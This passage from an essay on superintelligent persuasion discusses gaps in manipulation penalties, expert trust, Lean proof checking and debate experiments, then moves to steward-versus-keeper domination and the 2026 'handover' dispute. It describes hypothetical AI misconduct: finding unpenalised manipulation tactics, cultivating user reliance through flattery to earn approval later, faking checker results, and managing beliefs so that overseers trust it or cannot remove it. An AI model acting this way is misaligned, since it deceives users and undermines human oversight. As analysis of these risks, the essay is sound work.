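A list of forbidden techniques does not rely on the AI's conscience, but Armstrong objected that no such list could be complete. There is also reason to expect an AI to find the gaps, a problem AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". Byrnes compares it to his worry that an AI with a strong goal would get around softer motives, such as respect for social norms.

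Suppose an AI tries to convince 100 people. It gets one point for each person it convinces and loses 50 points for using a technique on the list. These numbers are invented.

| Technique | People convinced | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| False urgency | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Flattery | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Giving a false impression of what friends think | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Telling only the most moving stories | 60 | 0 | 60 |
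| Explaining the evidence fairly | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Without penalties, the AI would use threats. If the developers penalized threats, it would give people a false impression of what their friends think. If they penalized that too, it would switch to telling moving stories. It would explain the evidence fairly only once they had penalized every technique that works better, and a superintelligence could probably think of many that its developers couldn't.

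The problem would disappear if fair explanation were the most persuasive technique. Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics didn't make it more persuasive about public policy, which is a little evidence that this is true of today's systems. But that experiment tested only tactics people already knew about.

Developers could list the permitted techniques instead and penalize everything else. Wei and colleagues had some success with this when they trained small models to play prosecutors. This approach blocks techniques that nobody has thought of, if the developers can recognize that they aren't on the list. But "sharing evidence" would have to be on the list, and an AI that wanted to convince people could still choose which evidence to share.

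An AI that is scored on how many people it convinces has an incentive to find gaps in the penalties for manipulation. If it were scored instead on how well people understood the evidence on both sides, threats would gain it almost nothing and would hardly need a penalty. It might still cheat, for example by coaching people to repeat arguments they hadn't followed, so the developers would have to test people with questions the AI hadn't seen.

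## Can people have good reasons to believe what they cannot check?

Someone who asks a superintelligence whether two medicines are safe together may not know enough chemistry to follow the evidence for its answer, and on harder questions perhaps nobody could. The superintelligence might still be able to persuade people rationally, even though they can't weigh reasons they don't understand. People already believe a great deal on the word of doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't follow, and this usually seems sensible.

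### Reasons to trust an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Hardwig still thought people could gain knowledge this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that the word "blind" makes such trust sound unjustified. A patient may not know her doctor's reasons for prescribing a drug and still have reasons to think they are good. If a stranger states a difficult theorem, a listener has more reason to believe it if she recognizes him as a mathematics professor than if she sees that he is nine years old.

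Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, including how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she may notice that one expert rebuts every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. To show how interests can bias experts, he cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies.

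Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. To use them, a novice has to know whether the expert was right, and Goldman argues that she sometimes can, because a claim only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Patients can likewise notice that they have recovered, and a doctor with thousands of medicines to choose from is unlikely to keep picking the right one by luck.

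### When one adviser knows far more than anyone else

Most of this evidence gets much weaker when the expert is a superintelligence. It could probably win an argument with a human expert whether or not it was right, so winning would prove little. Human experts could confirm its competence only on questions whose answers they could check.

People could ask other AI systems whether they agree, but agreement is much weaker evidence when the advisers aren't independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI calls a drug safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it isn't. An answer of "safe" then multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If a second AI is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, two such answers multiply the odds by 9. But if the second AI just repeats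 the first, they multiply the odds by only 3. The same is true if it repeats the first AI only 80% of the time, as long as it is equally likely to repeat a correct answer and a mistake.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that a follower's careful choice of a guru might itself add some evidence. This reason doesn't apply to copies of one AI model, because they never chose each other. Models from rival companies might be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

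Evidence about an AI's interests is more reliable, because people can find out who owns the AI and what its training rewarded even if they can't follow its reasoning. An AI rewarded for users' approval has a conflict of interest rather like the drug companies'. But this evidence wouldn't reveal an aim that the AI had picked up without its developers noticing.

A track record would probably still be the best evidence. If a superintelligence had given correct answers about thousands of other pairs of medicines, a patient would have good reason to believe its answer about hers. But Gorin's patient liar also had a perfect record. A record is also evidence mainly about questions like those the adviser has already answered. Correct answers about medicines wouldn't show that a superintelligence was right about how much animal suffering matters.

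### A proof that almost nobody can read

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assessing the issue and assessing the experts. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by relying on proof-checking programs instead of either method.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

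Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take enormous effort, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI made it practical to produce them on a large scale.

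A day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

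*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to pass through a small program called the kernel. People who trust the kernel don't need to trust the 17 million lines or whoever wrote them. The kernel could have a bug, so Lean's developers recommend running other checkers too, in the hope that they don't all share it. In 2026 people found several bugs in Lean's checkers, and some worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. He still built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

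Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which would have given Claude an opportunity to fake the result if it had wanted to. But dozens of other people compiled the code and got an identical exported proof, and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the checks.

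Most people won't repeat these checks, so they still depend on testimony. But this testimony comes from many people, who used checkers written separately in different programming languages. The checkers are very unlikely to have all made the same mistake, so agreement among these people is much better evidence than agreement among a guru's followers.

These people have good reason to believe the theorem without knowing why it is true. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft meant to explain the proof to humans. The draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

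The proof also passes the test of changing what the speaker wants. Claude couldn't have persuaded the checkers to accept a proof that the hypothesis is false, whatever wording or emphasis it chose. The check doesn't depend on how clever the prover is, so it would work just as well on a proof from a superintelligence, as long as the superintelligence hadn't tampered with every checker. Step 5 of the argument, that a superintelligence settles what its listeners believe, would therefore be wrong here. This seems to me a clear counterexample to the strong claim. A vastly smarter mind could still choose which theorems to prove, but it couldn't make people believe false ones this way.

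### Why ethics has no proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean can only confirm the claim someone has written down, which may not be the claim people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written but would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that was true but weaker than the intended one would be more misleading, because Lean could accept a proof of it.

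In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results that came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code stated the main theorem.

Suppose a superintelligence offered a Lean proof that a country should introduce a universal basic income. Someone would have to define "should", and people who disagreed about the policy would probably disagree about the definition too. The proof would also need moral premises. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept, but egoists and altruists share no similar list of moral axioms. A checker could usefully confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, but the superintelligence could search thousands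 of harmless-looking premises for a set that implied whatever it wanted.

People could still check parts of a superintelligence's advice. Anyone can redo the arithmetic in a budget, or compare a forecast of next year's unemployment with the actual figure once it is published. The superintelligence could help by separating these parts from its judgments about what matters. This would show people where they were relying on its word, but not whether they were right to rely on it.

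### Two advisers and a judge

Where there is no checker, a person could listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems smarter than their judges. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognize a good objection rather than come up with it. Debate could also make Goldman's first kind of evidence useful again, because the two sides would be evenly matched.

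*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. With the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

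Confusion alone could explain part of this improvement, because people started at 41% and guessing between two answers gives 50%. After the debate, their accuracy was less than eight points above chance. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and weighted some more than others.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

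*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results for human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Every type of judge in that experiment did better with a debate than with a single adviser. AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds were the most accurate, at up to 78.5%.

Debate seems to help most when the judge is missing a fact. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that experiments have often used judges who lacked decisive evidence, such as a passage that only the debaters could read. The honest debater could win by quoting it. In studies of mathematics, coding and logic, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser. So debate may work better against advisers who selectively leave out facts than against reasoning that is too hard to follow.

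Moral and political questions are probably harder still. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training AI through debates judged by another AI, warns that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Human judges would presumably have the same trouble.

Two copies of one model also share their blind spots. If Wei Dai's honest but biased AI debated a copy of itself about ethics, both might miss the objection that mattered. Theoretical work that Carro and colleagues cite suggests that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that more varied juries might reduce this risk. Using different models as debaters might help for the same reason. However, laypeople could mostly understand the debaters in these debate experiments, so the results are weak evidence about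 a superintelligence.

### When following advice deepens reliance

As an adviser proves reliable, people tend to check it less. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an AI that can only give advice could take advantage of this. Oberman argues that being able to ignore such an AI keeps people safe only in a single exchange. Someone might start asking an AI for driving directions, find that the directions are usually right, and stop checking them. A year later, that person may be unable to find the way alone, although they still want to go to the same places.

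In the model, ε is the fraction of the time that a person does what the AI advises. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. Each message changes their reliance:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε means a message has less effect on someone who already follows most of the advice.

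The AI's reward is the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or it can cultivate reliance with a flattering but slightly less useful message. The flattering message earns less approval now. But users who rely on the AI rate the same answers higher and question it less, so it gains approval later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
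|---|---|---|
| ε | Fraction of behavior that follows the advice | 0 at the start |
| η | Strength of a cultivating message | 0.01 |
| δ | Rate at which reliance fades | 0 |
| c | Approval lost by cultivating in a round | 0.1 |
| α | Extra approval per round from a fully reliant user | 1 |
| γ | Patience: the weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's | 0.95 |

Cultivating pays only if the AI's patience is above a threshold:

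γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

With these values, γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. The AI's patience is 0.95, so in a long relationship it does best by cultivating.

Cultivation may not be worthwhile for the AI in a short session. A cultivating message in the first round lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to its approval in each later round. After discounting for patience, the extra approval over the 14 later rounds of a 15-round session is worth about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. A 16th round raises the total to about 0.102. So the AI's best strategy is never to cultivate in 15-round sessions, but to do so in 16-round ones.

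If the relationship has no end, Oberman's formulas imply that this AI would keep cultivating until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. With a patience of 0.99, it would continue until the user followed its advice about 90% of the time.

Cultivation fits Klenk's definition of manipulation because the AI chooses its message to build reliance, whether or not the message reveals any reasons. But a mediocre chatbot trained on approval would have the same incentive, so the model gives little support to the idea that greater intelligence turns influence into manipulation.

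In the model, good answers never increase reliance on the AI. In real life they do, and they should if Goldman is right about track records. The important question is whether people would rely on the AI less if its advice got worse. The model describes obedience more than persuasion, because it leaves out both changes in people's desires and people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from an odd route that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road.

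A company might check before launch that users don't follow its AI blindly. Oberman proves that no such check can guarantee much about later losses, because the AI's own messages change how much users rely on it. Two other safeguards do more, but neither covers everything.

The first is a fixed cap on ε. With a cap of 10%, people still follow their own plans at least nine times out of ten, which limits how much control they can lose in any round. But the AI still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap, and the cap can't undo what has already happened. Suppose an AI keeps telling a woman to sell her family's farm, which she could never buy back. If she has a 10% chance of following the advice each time, the chance that she still owns the farm after 50 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

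The other safeguard is to reset reliance regularly, which Oberman describes as a memory wipe. If the sessions are short enough, cultivating reliance is no longer worthwhile for the AI. A reset doesn't limit the AI's influence within a session, which could be large if the user trusts it from the start, and it wouldn't get the farm back. Wiping the AI's memory also leaves the user's memory intact. Someone who has followed its advice for a year will probably begin the next session trusting it, so resetting reliance might require time without the AI.

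A cap also limits good advice, and a reset also erases useful memories. Neither safeguard restores skills that people have lost through disuse.

Oberman also considers a kind adviser that only recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing as long as this continues. But as their reliance grows, they become less able to resist if the adviser changes, and Oberman concludes that the adviser's kindness is no guarantee against this.

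## Is a benevolent steward still different from a manipulative keeper?

Oberman's kind adviser only recommends what people would have chosen anyway. A superintelligence could also be kind more actively, by steering people away from harm. That would make it a steward, which looks after people or governs them for their own good. A keeper manages what people believe so that they go along with its own ends. There could still be a difference between the two, even though people might never find out which one they were living with.

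### One message, two senders

Suppose a superintelligence runs the services of a town below an old dam. One autumn it tells the residents that the dam has a 2% chance of failing that winter. It gives them the inspection reports and offers them free houses on higher ground. All of this is true, and nearly everyone moves. A steward would send this message because it wants the residents to be safe, while a keeper would send the same message, word for word, because it wants the valley for a data center.

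Serving your own ends doesn't by itself make you manipulative, although whose ends they serve is the obvious difference between the steward and the keeper. A shopkeeper who truthfully says that a coat is waterproof isn't manipulating anyone, even if he cares only about the sale. Likewise, if the reports are sound, the residents have good reasons to move, whatever the keeper wants with the valley.

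Their goals matter more if the facts change. If the dam had been safe, the steward would have said so, while the keeper would have looked for another way to empty the valley. The residents can rely on the keeper only while its plans happen to suit them. This difference is real even if nobody ever discovers it, just as a bridge that would collapse under a truck differs from a sound one even if no truck ever crosses either.

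The steward and the keeper use the same means, since they give the same message. But a steward can also use bad means. Suppose it expects fifty families to stay if they hear the true figure of 2%, so it tells them 40%. By most accounts this steward has manipulated the residents, and the keeper who gave the true figure may not have.

Disclosure gives a similar result. If the residents learned about the data center, they would be angry and might recheck the reports, but the reports would still give them a reason to leave. If they learned that the steward had made up the 40% figure, they would lose much of their reason for leaving.

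The difference between a steward and a keeper is clearer when the person refuses. Rosa, who is 84, reads the reports and decides she would rather accept a 2% risk than leave the house where she raised her children. A respectful steward might check that she has understood, install an alarm and leave her alone. A keeper would try again, perhaps with a message about her grandchildren, and an overbearing steward might do the same for Rosa's own good.

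A superintelligence that predicts people well can offer them a right to refuse, knowing that nobody will use it. That right still matters if the message was honest, because a resident with different reasons would have stayed, but it matters very little if the superintelligence would have found a different message to persuade that resident.

It also matters whether people can change their minds later. Rosa's neighbors can move back in the spring if their houses are still standing. But if a superintelligence had made them stop caring about the valley, they would no longer want to return, even though they could.

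### Manipulating people for their own good

The steward who said the risk was 40% could point out that the residents wanted to be safe and now are. Massimo Renzo would still object that the steward imposed its own end on them. His view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, develops Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. The residents reason well enough to decide to leave when told of a 40% risk, and the steward relies on this.

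The steward wants the residents to be safe, and so do they. But they also want to keep their homes and neighbors, and how much risk to accept for that was their decision. By inventing the number, the steward made the decision for them. Renzo's objection is strongest for someone like Rosa, who would have stayed if she had known the truth. It is weaker for a family that would have left at 2% anyway, though the steward lied to them as well.

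Others say manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. The encyclopedia tests this view with the case of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up new careers and makes the student better at examining her own beliefs, so she gains more autonomy than she lost. Defenders of the view can reply that the temporary loss still counts against the teacher, even if the later gain outweighs it.

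A teacher can excuse a student's temporary loss by pointing to a later gain in independence. The class ends after a term, and the student can then decide whether it was worth taking. A steward that looks after someone for life would have less right to this excuse, because it could always justify another temporary loss the same way, and the promised independence might never arrive.

Sarah Buss thinks the wrong of manipulation has little to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and depend on them to do so. She also thinks an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because it is a common part of human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves, and may even require, behavior that people could fairly call manipulative. Waiting a day to answer a message, to avoid seeming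 too keen, is not a serious wrong.

The encyclopedia gives two replies. The first is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, which is one way to lose autonomy. The second is that some kinds of manipulation may not be wrong if an autonomous person would consent to them.

That second reply concedes much to Buss, since it allows a steward to manipulate people in ways they would accept. But courtship is a poor model for living under a superintelligence, because both people in a courtship take part in the same practice, know roughly how it works, and can walk away. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it breaks the terms of a particular relationship. A couple's terms may allow a little mystery, but someone who asks a superintelligence how likely a dam is to fail expects the real number.

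### Influence that people have asked for

People often ask to have their beliefs changed. A woman who signs up for a statistics course wants this, though she can't know in advance which beliefs will change. If a superintelligence taught the course, it would predict better than any human teacher which examples would work on her, and she might have chosen it as her teacher for that reason. It would be strange to call this manipulation, especially on the grounds that the teaching was so good.

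People also ask for influence that doesn't work through argument. A man who wants to stop smoking might ask a friend to praise him each day he goes without a cigarette. The praise gives him no new evidence about smoking, but he wanted it and knows what it is for.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith says that when one person might change another's values, it matters ethically whether the other person actively consents, understands what they are getting into, and is free to decline. He says the method matters too. He is generally happy for others to present him with thought experiments to win him over to their moral views, but he would not want them to do it by adjusting his brain directly, as developers adjust AI models in training.

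A keeper could abuse a rule based on consent by choosing when to ask. It might wait until a man has quarreled with his wife, then offer to help him see his marriage more clearly. Consent therefore counts for more when the wish for help didn't come from the AI. Consent should also be specific, since someone who asks to learn statistics hasn't asked for new political opinions.

Suppose a woman agrees at eighteen to let a steward shape her character, and at forty she is glad she did. Her approval proves as little as the billionaire's approval of his charity adviser. Spending some months without the steward before deciding whether to continue would help, but it couldn't restore the person she was at eighteen.

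Carlsmith also thinks changing someone's values without consent is sometimes justified. He imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children and can only be stopped with a dart containing a drug that permanently makes him kinder and disloyal to Hitler. Carlsmith thinks firing the dart is permissible, but not simply because the Nazi has the wrong values. Firing it at a law-abiding man who likes stacking boxes of paperclips in his backyard would be a very different matter.

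This suggests a limit on even a well-meaning steward. The steward may perhaps interfere with people who are about to kill others, but it should not improve the values of people who are leaving everyone else alone. Rosa endangers only herself, so the steward would not be entitled to make her less attached to her house.

### C. S. Lewis and the conditioners

Small children can't consent to the values that adults teach them, and people who don't yet exist can't consent to anything. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific control over human nature to decide what all later generations would value. He thought a few hundred people, whom he called "conditioners", would use this power to rule billions, and that later generations would be weaker for it, however good their machines were.

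Lewis accepted that adults have always shaped children. But he thought good teachers in the past were bound by the same objective morality they taught, which he called the Tao. He compared them to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. Conditioners would not be bound by that morality and would decide what kind of conscience to produce, like a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

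Lewis gives the example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't, but thinks it would be useful for his son to believe it, he is conditioning the boy. Lewis would say so even if the father was thinking of the good of society. On this view, a benevolent steward that gave children whichever values made them happiest would still be conditioning them.

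Carlsmith doubts that Lewis can limit his argument to the conditioners. If there is no objective morality, the argument also applies to every parent and teacher, since they too would be passing on values they had chosen. A parent can't avoid this problem by asking what a small child values deep down, because the child may not have settled values yet.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with choosing who will exist. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who loves paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain. Bob is glad to exist, and nobody has overridden any earlier wishes of his.

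Suppose Carlsmith creates Bob because a machine will soon be available that can make either paperclips or joy, and he knows which one Bob will choose. Lewis would say Bob is only carrying out his creator's will. Carlsmith replies that Bob can think for as long as he likes, that no one is threatening him, and that he chooses joy because he loves it. Freedom isn't a fixed quantity that Carlsmith used up when he created Bob. Compatibilists can say the same about Ernie, whom a goddess created so that he would do what she wanted.

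This is a good reply to the idea that a planned person can't make his own choices. It is less useful for judging a steward, which would mostly deal with people who already exist. Lewis's own book starts by discussing a school textbook, which was read by children who already existed. Carlsmith agrees that his distinction doesn't settle every case and that everyday life is full of influences on existing people's values, such as art, therapy and friendship.

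He also describes a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Carlsmith still sees this as a possible tyranny. Yet the dictator needn't have lied to the copies, pressured them or changed their minds. If something is wrong here, it has to do with one man's power to decide what everyone after him will be like.

Carlsmith doesn't think that refusing to influence the future at all would clearly be better, because that leaves it to other people or to natural forces, which have produced harms such as smallpox. He wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term future, and he wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

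### A kind master

Carlsmith's dictator holds the kind of power that the political philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets her do as she pleases, but only because he is in the mood to, so she has good reason to keep him in that mood.

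A steward could dominate people without manipulating them at all. It might give the residents the true figure, answer all their questions and let Rosa stay in her house. But if nobody can overrule it, remove it or make it account for its decisions, she stays only because the steward allows it.

The two charges are independent, as different advisers to the town show.

| | People can overrule or remove the adviser | Nobody can |
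|---|---|---|
| **The adviser says 2%** | An honest engineer whom the town employs | An honest steward with unchecked power |
| **The adviser says 40%** | An engineer who exaggerates to get people moving | A steward that lies for people's own good |

People with almost no power can manipulate too. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that prisoners sometimes manipulate others as a low-key way of resisting a system that has taken away their freedom. A prisoner who plays on a guard's guilt manipulates the guard, even though the guard's side has nearly all the power.

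Some philosophers think Pettit's idea of freedom is too demanding. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could easily rule them but hates the idea, so he lives alone in the hills. It seems odd to say that his neighbors are unfree because of what he could do. Similarly, if the ability to take over were enough for domination, a superintelligence might dominate everyone from the day someone built it, however it behaved.

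Unlike the giant in the hills, the steward runs the town's services and decides who gets which house. So even someone who agrees with Kramer about the giant can object to a steward whose decisions people have to live with and can't challenge.

Letting people vote every year on whether to keep the steward is a real check only if the steward doesn't manipulate them, because a keeper that managed the voters' beliefs could win every election. Even with an honest steward, the vote could be a weaker check if nobody else understood the dam. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People in that position could still dismiss a steward, but they would have little basis for deciding whether they should.

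A steward could also take more power by accusing others of manipulation. It might say that Rosa wants to stay only because local politicians have manipulated her, so her choice doesn't count. The encyclopedia mentions a similar worry about Akerlof and Shiller's *Phishing for Phools*, which calls many sales practices manipulative. The critic Sarah Skwire suspects that the two economists call them that because they consider the resulting purchases irrational.

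Sophie Gibert would probably treat the two charges as more closely related. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it violates some other right. If people have a right to govern their own lives, a steward that lies to them and an honest one that they can't remove might both violate it, though in different ways. A promise never to lie would fix only the first violation.

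### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Critics call the idea of entrusting humanity's future to AI "handover" or "handoverism".

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thinks people in the industry accept this future because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it. In November, he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that it gave his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

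*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) attacks the optimistic version of handover, in which a benevolent AI keeps people comfortable but they no longer decide where their civilization is going. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most people would have consented to it. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who takes the other side. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

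Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on November 25, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show AI drives more safely, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

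Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

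Other leaders had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was gloomier, repeating his view that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence, though he also supports technology to enhance the human brain.

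Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Castro writes that Amodei compared it with autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Pettit's objection to the kind master, because it doesn't depend on the ruler being bad.

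Amodei distinguished governing people from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei considers automation clearly desirable for many such tasks. Amodei also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

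Amodei's distinction works well for cars, because the passenger still chooses the destination. It works less well for another idea that Mills attributes to him. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. An AI that decided what to reward would strongly influence how people lived, even if no parliament had given it the power to govern.

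On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to increase people's power over their own lives, and they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Not everyone found these statements reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements, but thinks that neither Amodei nor his rivals have a workable alternative to handover. The only alternative Mowshowitz finds no worse than handover is not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing makes it reasonable to infer that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have said so more explicitly.

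Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they reject a steward that nobody can remove. But people could stay formally in charge of a superintelligence and still get most of their information from it, including information about how much power to give it. Alexander would hand over control only after people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI was aligned, but a keeper that was good at managing beliefs would easily convince them that it was.
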